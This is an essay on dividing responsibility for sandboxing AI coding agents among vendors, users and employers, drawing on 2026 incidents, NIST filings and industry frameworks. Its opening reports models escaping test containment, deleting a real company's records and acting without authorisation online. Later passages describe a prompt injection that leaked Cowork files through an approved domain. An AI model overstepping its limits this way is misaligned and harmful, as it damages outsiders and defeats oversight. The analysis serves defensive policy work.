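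In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but in a later assessment it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the real company's records. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Irregular had built that environment too. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation that will initially run for eight weeks.

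Both companies stopped some of their work while they changed their procedures. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and moved the riskiest internal ones into stronger isolation. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Its outside testers must now verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, have the model try to break out under supervision, and state in the prompt what is off limits. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also announced new security protocols. OpenAI wrote that it now requires its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work, and that many jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard.

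In a separate case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This time the model was meant to have internet access, so an accidental opening cannot explain its actions.

These cases are weak evidence about ordinary customers, because the models were instructed to attack something and ran without the released products' safeguards. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, and reports that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents the company examined closely. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures did not make an industry pattern, but it called the risk "no longer hypothetical".

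They are much better evidence that agents can harm people who took no part in running them. The victims had not agreed to the tests and did not know about them. The models got in through weak passwords and an exposed debugging page. The testers had only one connection to close, whereas every organisation on the internet would have to fix every such weakness to be safe from one badly sealed test. Some victims could easily have protected themselves, and one who could have fixed a password in five minutes looks like a cheap cost avoider by Calabresi's test, but a weak password doesn't give anyone permission to break in.

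The incidents cast doubt on vendors' skill at containment. Anthropic and its contractor left a gap in containment for months, and OpenAI's models found a flaw in their closed environment. If the companies that know these models best can't reliably contain them in their own tests, customers have reason to want protection that doesn't depend on the vendor. That justifies a second boundary but doesn't excuse the vendor from building the first, since the outsiders could not have supplied either one.

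The PyPI case also shows how hard it is to protect outsiders with a coding agent's ordinary network rules. Developers need package registries, so their sandboxes usually allow access to them. To stop an agent from publishing a malicious package, a sandbox would have to block uploads to a registry while still allowing downloads.

### Four strengths of duty

"Vendors must build containment in" could mean anything from offering an optional sandbox to shipping one that nobody can remove. The argument's premises support some of these demands better than others.

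| What the vendor must do | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a sandbox | Claude Code, where the user turns it on | Foreseeable harm, the vendor's knowledge and its lower cost |
| Turn it on by default | Codex on the user's computer | The same reasons, and people's tendency to keep quiet defaults |
| Make it hard to turn off | NVIDIA's advice that no approval should let an agent edit its own configuration | Users who are tired, deceived or unable to judge, and harm to outsiders |
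| Forbid turning it off | claude.ai, where no setting opens the user's disk | Mainly harm to outsiders |

The duty to offer a sandbox needs the least justification. Even if every user were an expert who chose settings with care, it would be wasteful for a million people to each build their own sandbox. A very small project might meet this duty by telling users which existing sandbox works with its agent.

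The argument for requiring vendors to turn the sandbox on by default depends on what people do when nobody prompts them. The evidence on defaults is thin but mostly supports it, and a mistaken restriction is easier to notice and undo than a missing one. The case is especially strong for products aimed at people who can't read commands. It is weaker for a tool whose sandbox blocks much of its users' normal work, because they will soon turn it off and may never turn it back on.

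Making the sandbox hard to remove is a response to approval fatigue and deception. The employee whom a researcher tricked in Anthropic's February exercise could presumably have been tricked into clicking "allow" just as easily. NVIDIA recommends that only a person editing the file directly be able to change an agent's configuration. The user keeps full control, but a planted instruction and one careless click can no longer change the settings. By that measure, OpenAI made the sandbox too easy to remove when it gave the flag with its longest and most alarming name the alias `--yolo`.

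A complete ban on turning containment off needs much more support than containment by default. The cost argument counts against a ban, because users with unusual needs would have no way around a limit that doesn't suit them. The fact that most people keep defaults doesn't support a ban either, because it doesn't apply to the few who deliberately change them. The objections from ownership and autonomy also apply fully to a ban.

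Harm to outsiders is the best reason to ban users from removing an agent's limits, but it applies to only some of those limits. A developer who gives an agent free access to their own photographs mostly risks losing them, while one who lets it attack any address on the internet puts other people's systems at risk. A vendor could therefore have a duty to keep some network limits in place even when the user wants to remove them, but no similar duty to limit access to the user's files. Even then, a determined attacker could use another agent or modify an open-source one, so the ban would mainly restrain careless users and honest ones with unusual needs.

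Vendors object to rules that prescribe a design. Anthropic told NIST that the technology is changing too quickly for mandated designs and that any specific technical requirement risks being too narrow or too broad. Anthropic has an interest in opposing such rules because it would be subject to them, but the history of Codex on Windows gives its objection some support, since OpenAI had to replace its first design. The objection is weaker against a duty that specifies the result. For example, a rule that an agent may not write outside the chosen folder until the user opens another would let each vendor decide how to enforce it.

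A company can impose its own bans on what agents do, so the vendor doesn't have to. NVIDIA recommends company-wide lists of forbidden files and network addresses that employees cannot override, even by approving an action. The employer decides what goes on the lists, and the vendor's job is to supply a reliable way to enforce them, without gaps such as Claude Code's `excludedCommands`.

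## The argument that users must control their own machines

Pi is a coding agent that its developer, Mario Zechner, deliberately made without permission prompts or a built-in sandbox. It gives a model four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running shell commands, and every command has all the rights of the user who started the program. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, argues that safeguards inside an agent achieve little and that people who want isolation should run Pi in a container.

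### Pi and the charge of security theatre

Zechner's main reason is that an agent that can read private data, run code and use the network can also send that data out. Blocking the network would prevent this but would leave the agent "mostly useless", and an attacker can get around a list of permitted domains. Zechner therefore calls the security measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater". He adds that everybody turns them off anyway to get work done, so Pi might as well start with them off.

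He also wanted a tool he could control. He had preferred Claude Code for most of his work, but its built-in instructions and tools changed with every release, which disrupted his workflow. He disliked agents that add text to the model's input without showing the user.

The charge of security theatre fits permission prompts fairly well, since only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command. It also fits lists of permitted domains, because data left Cowork through an approved domain.

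The charge doesn't fit Codex's default sandbox. Zechner writes that once an agent can write and run code, it is "pretty much game over", but the operating system puts the same limits on code that Codex writes as on any other command. A script that tries to write to the home directory or open a network connection fails. Codex is still useful offline because it can edit the project, run local tests, and ask the user when it needs to download something.

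Zechner also leaves out accidental deletion. `rm -rf ~/` needs no network, so even a sandbox with an open connection would have saved the developer's home directory in December 2025. "Everybody" is an exaggeration, at least for Claude Code, where, by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

People who defend user control may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that vendors should impose no limits and should leave containment to whoever runs the agent. The weak claim is that vendors may ship limits, even ones that are on by default, as long as users can inspect, adjust and remove them. Zechner defends only his own design and tells people who want guardrails to use a different tool, so he doesn't make the strong claim.

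### The owner's authority

People are generally entitled to decide what software does on a computer they own. An owner may delete every file on it by hand, so a vendor needs a good reason to stop the owner from letting a program do the same. A vendor that sets a limit the owner can't remove substitutes its own judgement for the owner's.

Most of the limits in dispute, however, restrict the agent rather than the owner. With Codex's sandbox on, the owner can still open a terminal and delete anything. An agent that empties the home directory during a cleanup acts against the owner's wishes, so a sandbox that prevents this protects the owner's authority. The complaint is persuasive only against a limit that the owner cannot lift. Even then, the owner loses one use of one product and can still do the job by hand or with another agent.

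Owning a computer also doesn't mean owning everything on it. A laptop may hold a spouse's photographs, as in Nick Davidov's case, or the addresses of a shop's customers, and its network connection reaches strangers' systems. A defender of user control can answer that any program can affect other people's data and systems. A browser lets its user upload a customer list to a public website, and few people think the browser's maker should prevent it. That answer is good when the user decides to upload the list, but weaker when an agent uploads it without anyone deciding that it should, because the owner never exercised the authority that the argument is meant to protect.

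### What only the user knows

Users know things that vendors don't, as Anthropic (2026) in effect conceded to NIST. For example, deleting a database may be routine on a test server but disastrous on a live one.

The configuration that the user ptgamr describes in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review* shows how specific this knowledge can be. It adds three extensions to Pi. One applies fixed rules, another runs shell commands in a sandbox, and the third has a model review requests for exceptions. The fixed rules forbid the agent from opening anything outside the project, or any file whose name suggests it contains secrets, such as one ending in `.env` or `.key`.

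A separate list contains the commands that may run outside the sandbox after review. It includes `docker compose exec app python manage.py test`, which runs this project's tests. ptgamr advises against listing the shorter `docker compose exec app`, because that would also cover an interactive shell. No vendor could have written this list in advance, because it depends on how one team runs its tests.

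But users who know their files well may know little about how an agent could reach them. A rule based on file names would presumably miss a password in an ordinary settings file. An agent can also reach the same file by more than one route, so ptgamr recommends testing the rules through both Pi's file-reading tool and a shell command. Many users would not think of the shell test. Prasakis's survey suggests that others never apply what they know.

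These are good reasons to give users a working sandbox and sensible starting rules, but not to give the vendor the final decision, since the vendor still doesn't know which database is live. ptgamr's own set-up divides the work in much this way, with the extensions enforcing a list that the user supplies.

### Independence from the vendor

When a vendor builds the sandbox for its own agent, a single mistaken assumption or update can affect both. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, and later made auto mode the default in Claude Code for many of its customers. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic, rather than the user, decided to make them. A container a user sets up keeps the same limits when the agent inside it changes.

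Anthropic's record supports this argument up to a point. Its engineers found that standard components, such as gVisor and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), held up across their products, while the parts they had built themselves failed. The repair of the Cowork leak shows how hard it is for a vendor to avoid building its own parts. Anthropic added a second proxy of its own inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries a token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

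This record is evidence for using well-tested parts, whoever assembles them, so it doesn't directly support user control. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt, which a careful user might also choose. But a user who builds a sandbox from them still has to connect them with mounts, proxies and scripts that nobody else has tested. ptgamr's three extensions run with the user's full rights, and ptgamr warns readers to review the source code before running them.

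Standard components can't guarantee containment either. Forkast, a news site, reports a flaw that let code escape from the virtual machine in local Cowork sessions, and attributes such flaws to the custom code that connects agents to their surroundings. If the report is right, the custom code left a way out of the virtual machine even though the hypervisor was sound.

Users can have a boundary that is independent of the agent's vendor without writing it themselves. Red Hat describes running Claude's sandboxes in OpenShell, an NVIDIA product, on Red Hat's platform. OpenShell can apply network rules to individual programs, which it identifies by a digital fingerprint of each program's file. For example, it can let the agent's own program contact GitHub but block `curl` from doing so. Red Hat is promoting its own platform, and its customers would have to trust both Red Hat and NVIDIA, but the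 agent's vendor would no longer be the only company enforcing the agent's limits.

A vendor can meet part of this concern by publishing its code, as Anthropic has done with Claude Code's sandbox runtime. Outsiders can then look for flaws, though they have to look again after each update. Users who run the agent inside a boundary of their own may need to turn off the vendor's sandbox if it won't start there.

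### Work that fixed limits block

ptgamr considered the usual advice, to run Pi in a container, and found it awkward for projects that depend on Docker Compose, a tool that starts several containers together, such as a web server and its database. The agent would need the Docker socket, which would defeat much of the container's purpose. So a standard form of isolation can fit badly even with a common way of building web applications.

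A limit can also block work that would improve security. Willison discusses a case in which Claude Code's auto mode let the agent start a malicious program. The agent then recognised the compromise and proposed a command to stop the program, but auto mode's classifier blocked it. Someone at the keyboard could have run the command by hand, but there may be no one there when an agent works unattended. Like the researcher who reported the case, Willison still thinks unattended agents should run in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with restricted network access.

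Few of the limits in current coding agents are fixed. Codex and Claude Code both let a user working alone remove all of them, so complaints about blocked work are mostly about lost time. The harder problem is that the exceptions are often much too broad. A Claude Code user who exempts Docker from the sandbox to run one test gives the agent a route to the whole machine. ptgamr's configuration lets one named command run outside the sandbox, and only after a review. Its network exceptions are similarly narrow, because approving a destination opens that connection but leaves the command inside the sandbox.

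Vendors could offer exceptions this narrow themselves, which would help users more than removing the sandbox would.

### Small firms and gatekeepers

Zechner built Pi as a personal project, and a law that required every agent to have a certified sandbox might have stopped him from releasing it. ACT (2026), the App Association, which represents small and medium-sized software firms, raised a similar concern with NIST. It argues that programmes often shut out small firms without an explicit rule, because they are designed for firms with "hyperscale capacity" or a large administrative staff. As a precedent, it cites a Reuters report that the US defence department's cybersecurity requirements had led some small suppliers to reconsider or leave the business.

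ACT still wants a baseline of practices that most developers could follow, with stricter expectations for agents that hold more authority, such as those with powerful credentials. In its policy principles, ACT also says that whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have an incentive to do so. This is close to Calabresi's test, which often places the duty on the vendor.

Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the filings NIST received, more than 80 of them substantive, and found that only ACT had directly raised the effect on competition. They doubt that large firms could capture the rules at present, because many kinds of company supply parts of an agent and none dominates. They are more concerned about the choice of a standard, because if NIST adopted one company's design, every other firm would have to build to it. A required enforcement layer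 could have the same effect, as could a voluntary standard if government buyers and insurers began to demand it.

In one of the filings, Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, recommends virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. This is sound security advice, but a rule requiring virtual machines would suit firms that already use them and burden a small project that relies on bubblewrap. A rule requiring only that an agent stay inside the chosen folder would burden that project much less, since it could reuse an existing open-source sandbox.

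Anthropic has also warned about concentration, though in a different part of the market. It told NIST that competition would suffer if a few "gatekeepers" controlled the tools that agents connect to. It also worried about companies that stand between agents and websites and could block agents or charge them for access. These warnings are not objections to sandboxes, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in giving its agents open access. Its arrangement for connectors, the links between Claude and other services, comes close to the weak claim. Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors it has reviewed but lets users add others, and advises them to try those in a sandbox before connecting real data.

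### Phones and app stores

Owners and manufacturers have argued about control of computers before, most visibly over phones. When Apple opened the iPhone's App Store in 2008, it used a sandbox to keep each app out of other apps' data, and it decided which apps owners could install. The main disputes were about installation. In 2010 US copyright officials allowed owners to "jailbreak" their phones, or break the software lock to run other programs. The EU's Digital Markets Act made Apple accept rival app stores in the EU from 2024, but apps from those stores still run in the sandbox.

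Apple has required apps in the Mac App Store to use a sandbox since 2012, but owners can install programs from elsewhere that don't use one. The same machine can therefore offer both containment and freedom to choose software, which is roughly what supporters of the weak claim want for agents.

Apple's phone sandbox mostly confines apps that other companies wrote, while the vendor of a coding agent usually confines its own product. The argument for an independent boundary is therefore stronger for agents than it was for phone apps.

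Most phone apps also work mainly with their own data, so they are fairly easy to separate. A coding agent has to use compilers, databases and files that belong to other programs, and OpenAI's engineers rejected Microsoft's app sandbox for Codex for much the same reason. Strict limits therefore hinder an agent's user more than they hinder a phone's owner.

But agent users can escape a vendor's limits more easily than phone owners could. An iPhone owner who disliked Apple's rules had to jailbreak the phone or buy a different one, while a developer who dislikes Claude Code's rules can install Pi in a few minutes. So a vendor's limits on its own agent are a small threat to owners' control of their machines. Limits set by the operating system's maker could be a much larger threat. If Microsoft required all agents on Windows to use its new containers, the dispute over phones would return on the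 PC, and users would need some way to opt out.

### When the employer owns the laptop

People who argue for user control usually assume that one person owns the computer, runs the agent and suffers any loss it causes. At work, these roles are often split. Suppose a bank gives an analyst a laptop with an agent on it. The bank owns the laptop and is responsible to its customers for their records, but the analyst sets the agent's tasks and knows which spreadsheet is the only current copy.

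If the bank forbids the agent to open customer files, the analyst cannot object that users must control their own machines, because the bank owns the machine. Vendors already let companies set such limits. Companies that use Cowork, for instance, can restrict which folders employees may share with the agent, according to Anthropic. The control that vendors advertise to these companies may therefore leave employees with less.

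The analyst is still entitled to know what the agent can reach, since nobody can work responsibly with an agent without knowing this. The analyst is also entitled to tighten those limits. The bank may have good reasons to stop employees from giving an agent more access, but it rarely has a good reason to make them give it more than the task needs. And if the bank locks a setting that later lets data leak, it can't fairly blame the analyst for leaving that setting in place.

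The positions partly reverse when the analyst uses a personal laptop for work, because the bank owns the records and credentials but not the machine. The bank can refuse to let an agent use those credentials outside an approved container, but it has little standing to decide what the same agent does with the analyst's holiday photos.

The weak claim therefore needs a clearer statement of who holds the right. The machine's owner should be able to adjust and remove the agent's limits, subject to the rights of people whose data the machine holds. Everyone who runs the agent should at least be able to inspect those limits.

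### When anyone can change the code

Agent Safehouse's *Pi Coding Agent* (2026) lists Pi as open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Zechner urges people who dislike Pi's design to make their own version. If he added a sandbox that users couldn't turn off, somebody could remove it and publish the changed version the same day. So it makes little sense to require an open-source author to stop users from removing limits.

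Vendors still have a duty to choose safe defaults, because most people run software as it comes. Pi is a test case for how far that duty extends. Zechner writes that it "assumes you know what you're doing", a reasonable assumption for a tool he built for himself and described openly. But Ronacher (2026) reports in *Pi* that the tool is also the agent inside OpenClaw, a project that went viral in January 2026 and lets people direct an agent through a chat service. Someone who installs OpenClaw may never have heard of Pi or read Zechner's warning.

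Whoever packages an expert's tool for the public takes on much of a vendor's duty, because they choose the audience and the new defaults. The original author would have a hard time controlling those choices. Zechner gave Pi's code away and could not have known who would build on it. He can still be expected to warn the people who do, and he does so plainly in his post.

Glukhov notes in *Pi Coding Agent Review* that Pi moved to Earendil Works in May 2026 and that the version released that August still had no built-in sandbox. An organisation with staff could provide one more easily than a developer working alone, so limited resources are now a weaker excuse, depending on how large Earendil Works is.

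Pi's makers do help users isolate it. Its documentation describes four methods and what each leaves exposed. One, an extension called Gondolin, runs the agent's commands in a small virtual machine, but the commands inherit the host's environment variables, which may contain secret keys. The documentation warns users not to rely on Gondolin to protect credentials unless they change this. CISA would call such instructions a hardening guide, but they are much more useful than a bare statement that the user is responsible.

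A vendor that leaves out permission prompts can still have a duty to make its agent ask before running other people's code. OSV's *CVE-2026-54325* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, records that versions of Pi before 0.79.0 loaded extensions from a project's `.pi` folder without asking whether the user trusted the project. Extensions are programs, so opening a stranger's project could run their code. Claude Code had the same kind of flaw with hooks.

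Pi now prompts the user first. Corgea's *Pi Agent*, a security notice, points out that the fix "does not change Pi's security model", because a user who trusts the project still gets no containment. But the fix is consistent with Zechner's view of user control. The owner's authority over the machine is a reason to let the owner run anything and to require the owner's agreement before a stranger runs something on it.

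### Which claim the arguments support

None of the five arguments establishes the strong claim, that vendors should impose no limits.

| Argument | What it asks for | Why it doesn't support the strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has authority over the machine | A way to remove limits on the owner's own files | A default that the owner can change leaves the owner in charge |
| Only the user knows what matters | Rules the user can set for folders, commands and connections | Users can correct a vendor's rules more easily than they can build a sandbox |
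| A vendor's boundary isn't independent | Published code, and freedom to use an outside boundary | An outside boundary can usually work alongside the vendor's |
| Fixed limits block legitimate work | Narrow exceptions that users can grant | A limit with good exceptions blocks little |
| Mandatory controls favour large firms | Rules that small projects can follow | It concerns what governments require, not what vendors choose to ship |

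The best argument for the strong claim is Zechner's charge that the safeguards are theatre, because a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed relaxed in isolated environments, and if the isolation were useless, they would have been safer without it. This is a good reason to remove a prompt that nobody reads, or to stop presenting a weak network limit as protection against hostile code. It doesn't apply to a sandbox that reliably stops an agent from deleting the home directory.

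It is easier to defend a milder version of the strong claim, under which some vendors may ship an agent without limits if they aim it at experts and say clearly what they have left out. Pi does this, and developers who want full control benefit. But if every vendor followed Pi, people who couldn't set up a container would have no contained agent to choose.

The weak claim fits well with a duty to turn containment on by default. The right to inspect limits should be the least controversial part, since it conflicts with none of the reasons for that duty. The right to remove limits is harder to defend when a limit protects people other than the user. That right also has to belong to a person, because an agent that could edit its own settings could use an override meant for the owner.

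## How frameworks divide responsibility across the stack

If a vendor should ship its agent with containment switched on, and the machine's owner may loosen it, both share responsibility for containing the agent. In the first half of 2026, several industry bodies and governments published documents on how to divide that responsibility. The most detailed ones build on cloud computing, where providers and customers faced a similar problem years earlier.

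### The cloud model and where agents strain it

Under the cloud's shared-responsibility model, the provider secures the service and the customer secures what it puts in the service, such as its data, accounts and settings. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Shared Responsibility Model Explained* (2020), a company's security team keeps some duties after a move to the cloud, while the provider takes on others. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) describes a failure on the customer's side. In June 2017, a misconfigured storage folder at Deep Root Analytics exposed 198 million American voter records. Amazon's infrastructure had worked, but the customer had not turned on the available access controls.

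The model assumes that the service runs on the provider's machines. But with a coding agent such as Codex, the vendor's harness runs on the customer's computer and works with the customer's files and credentials.

The model also assumes that a customer's data doesn't change how the service behaves. A cloud storage service only stores a file, but an agent may read it and follow an instruction hidden in it. PointGuard AI notes that prompt injection can involve the AI model's design, the application's logic and the checks on input. A different company may have built each of these.

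Pik adds that agents, unlike rented cloud machines, remember earlier instructions, decide on their own to call outside services, and pass their results to other machines that trust them. They often do this through tools run by another company. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. Pik describes a team that found 14 connected tool servers, three of which had changed in the previous week without review. Pik's company, Backslash, sells software that monitors such changes, but the risk exists whether or not his count is accurate.

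### Who has to supply the sandbox

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include Cisco, Meta, IBM and Anthropic. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers, from the business that uses it down to the model, and describes eight kinds of party. The framework's governing principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each component. Companies that supply agent software must ensure "framework security and sandboxing" and have primary responsibility for safety controls on the agent's use of tools. Developers who build applications with that software have a supporting role.

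CoSAI's list of duties assigns the sandbox to the agent supplier. But elsewhere in the framework, platform providers supply "secure containerization" and application developers configure the environment in which the agent runs. One table also makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems", with the agent supplier only in support. This difference hardly matters for Codex, because OpenAI wrote both the harness and the product around it, but it matters a good deal for OpenClaw, which other people built around Pi. Under the list, Pi's makers would supply the sandbox, while the table suggests that OpenClaw's makers are accountable for safety.

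CoSAI's summary of cloud arrangements also doesn't clearly follow the one-party principle. It describes the customer's part in 20 cells and marks 11 of them "shared". CoSAI defines "shared" as separate, complementary obligations, so these cells don't strictly break the principle. But in another seven cells, the customer has "full accountability" for a layer that the provider also "owns and operates". More detailed tables in the appendix resolve much of this, for instance by making the customer responsible for the operating system and the provider responsible for the physical machines.

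The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, had already divided 247 control objectives among a cloud provider, a model provider, an "orchestrated service provider", an application provider and the customer in an earlier catalogue. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on that catalogue by mapping the five roles onto ten layers of an agent system. It adds an Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", including when an agent delegates work to sub-agents.

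CoSAI focuses mainly on who must look after each component, while the Agent Owner is the one who answers for what the agent did. Both responsibilities can apply to the same event. If a bank were the Agent Owner, it could not excuse a leak by saying the vendor built the sandbox, but the vendor would still have had to build it properly.

The Frontier Model Forum lists sandboxing among the practices deployers can use, and assigns developers the task of making models resist attacks. It mentions harness providers but assigns them no tasks. Its list of practices for deployers matches one in Anthropic's March letter to NIST almost word for word, so the two documents aren't independent support for dividing responsibility this way.

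"Deployer" is also ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum describes deployers as those who serve an agent to users. By that description, OpenAI is a deployer of Codex and is responsible for the sandbox. A company that gives Codex to its employees could also count as a deployer. A reader who assumes that "deployer" always means the customer will think the brief supports much less vendor responsibility than its wording does.

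In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls it the world's first designed specifically for agents. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a summary for companies, says the recommended controls include sandboxing code execution, listing trusted servers and limiting the agent's ability to write to databases. IMDA's *MGF for Agentic AI* says that trustworthy deployment also depends on end users. According to Mondaq, the organisation should first tell those users what the agent may do, how it handles data and what they are responsible for.

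In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate led agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in issuing joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA, one of the American partners, had argued in 2023 that security belongs with manufacturers. The guidance arranges its best practices by stage, starting with an agent's design, then its development and deployment. In its announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance also warns against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Much of this advice is for the organisation that adopts an agent, because only that organisation can decide which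 tasks are low-risk.

| Document | Parties it addresses | Containment | What the customer or user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI, May 2026 | Eight kinds of party | Agent suppliers provide sandboxing; platform providers supply secure containers | Classify data; define how far the agent may act alone |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Five roles and an Agent Owner | Each control has its own owner, mapped across ten layers | The Agent Owner answers for everything the agent does |
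| Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | Developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, third parties, users | Deployers sandbox the agent | Users decide what the agent is for and which permissions it gets |
| IMDA, January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents, and their end users | The deploying organisation sandboxes code execution | End users use the agent responsibly |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Strict privilege controls on every deployment | Keep agents to low-risk tasks |

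Much of the apparent disagreement between frameworks comes from not separating companies that buy a finished agent from companies that build their own. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) makes this distinction. Vendors of AI platforms "must enforce sandboxing, permissions, and safe APIs", while their customers vet extensions and manage integrations. A company that builds its own agent on someone else's model is responsible for the system's design and security. In both cases, whoever assembled the harness is responsible for containing the agent.

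### What Anthropic said, and what a security vendor made of it

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, but does not assign an owner to any of these components. It says that security depends on "choices made by every party involved" and encourages customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent.

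Pik's article credits Anthropic with a framework in which the model provider is responsible for the model and the deploying organisation is responsible for the other three components, and it calls this the "core message". Backslash sells products for those three, so Pik has a commercial reason to tell customers that those components are their responsibility.

Pik's division fits a company that rents access to a model and writes its own harness, but not one that uses Claude Code, whose harness Anthropic wrote, or Cowork, for which Anthropic also built the virtual machine. Customers can configure parts of these products but can't control their design.

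In its letter to NIST, Anthropic recommends sandboxing to organisations that "build out their own agentic workflows", which gives Pik's reading some support. But Anthropic also writes that the boundaries in its own products are set at different points, and that each boundary should be "a deliberate choice matched to what the agent can reach". Anthropic makes much of that choice itself for those products.

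### What companies told NIST

Anthropic's letter answered a request for information about securing agents, which drew 932 public comments by Pik's count. Wallsten and Lam reviewed the substantive comments and found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing security frameworks rather than write a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre, were among those that took this position.

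An enforced limit outside the model also had wide support. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one control that applies a fixed rule whatever the model decides. Two of the policy organisations that filed, CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's 5–6% figure for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from a different model and test, but even that rate is too high for an agent protected only by its model.

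The most frequently recommended set of controls was isolation, least privilege and monitoring while the agent runs. Some of the companies that recommended isolation, such as Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Cognition AI argues more specifically for virtual machines over containers. Its argument is good when the danger is code that tries to break out, but a virtual machine does not stop data from leaving through a permitted connection.

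Trade associations, including BSA, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the App Association, wanted any guidance to be voluntary, based on risk and free of prescribed designs. The App Association's concern about small firms is part of the case for user control. A company can want every agent to have an enforced limit and oppose a rule requiring one without contradicting itself, but a voluntary standard would do little for customers whose vendor ignores it.

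Anthropic and Microsoft also pointed out a gap in NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that occur "without lawful authority". An agent that destroys files using rights its user gave it arguably has that authority. Anthropic adds that all seven example incidents in NIST's incident response guidance begin with "an attacker". The deletion of the home directory in December 2025 involved no attacker, so a company that copied those examples into its emergency plan might not have treated it as an incident. Pik advises companies to add such cases to their plans without waiting for NIST, which was still developing guidance when Wallsten and Lam wrote in June 2026.

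### A leak through an approved domain

The leak in Claude Cowork is a useful test of these frameworks because the sandbox worked as designed. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's allowlist of permitted domains let the uploads through because it checked only their destination.

The attacker wrote the malicious file, but the user might have brought it into the folder by saving an email attachment. Users have some control over which files they save, but they can't be expected to search every document for hidden instructions before asking an agent to go through the folder. That would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

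Anthropic wrote the allowlist, and customers couldn't remove Anthropic's own service from it and keep using the product. Singapore's recommended controls wouldn't have blocked this route either. Even if a bank had allowed only trusted servers and run all the agent's code in a sandbox, the files would still have leaked, because Anthropic's server was one of the trusted ones.

Hardly anyone could have noticed an upload, because neither the customer's monitoring software nor Anthropic's servers could identify it. Anthropic had the best chance of finding the weakness beforehand, because it wrote the filter and knew that its service accepted uploads to any account. An outsider found it instead, and only Anthropic could fix the product.

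CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection makes a company's chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The platform provider is accountable for isolation, and the application developer for the controls on what data the chatbot can reach. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may use. In Cowork, Anthropic fills the first three roles, so the customer would be accountable for leaving sensitive files within the agent's reach and Anthropic for nearly everything else, which seems fair.

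Pik's division gives a much worse answer because it assigns the harness and the environment to the customer, who would then be responsible for a list they could not safely change. The Frontier Model Forum's brief would lead to the same mistake if "deployer" meant the customer. The brief's broader principle, that guidance should follow "direct control", correctly makes Anthropic responsible.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, if the customer is the Agent Owner, the customer is accountable for the upload even though it had no way to block it. This position can be defended. Suppose the folder held a law firm's client records. The clients gave their records to the firm, not to Anthropic, and the firm decided to let an agent read them. The firm owes them an explanation and perhaps more, but it couldn't have repaired the allowlist.

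The joint guidance contains the most useful precaution for the customer. If the firm had kept Cowork away from client records, as the warning about sensitive data suggests, the same attack would have stolen much less data. The firm could have done this without knowing anything about the allowlist.

### Whether sharing leaves gaps

When several parties share a duty, each may assume that another is handling it, and each can blame another when something goes wrong. CoSAI (2026) introduces its framework by describing the aftermath of an accident, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. PointGuard AI makes a similar complaint about overlapping layers.

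Anthropic and Irregular, two specialist firms working together on security tests, misunderstood each other about whether the test environment had internet access. A vendor and its customers are even more likely to misunderstand who is doing what, because there are many customers and most of them never speak to the vendor.

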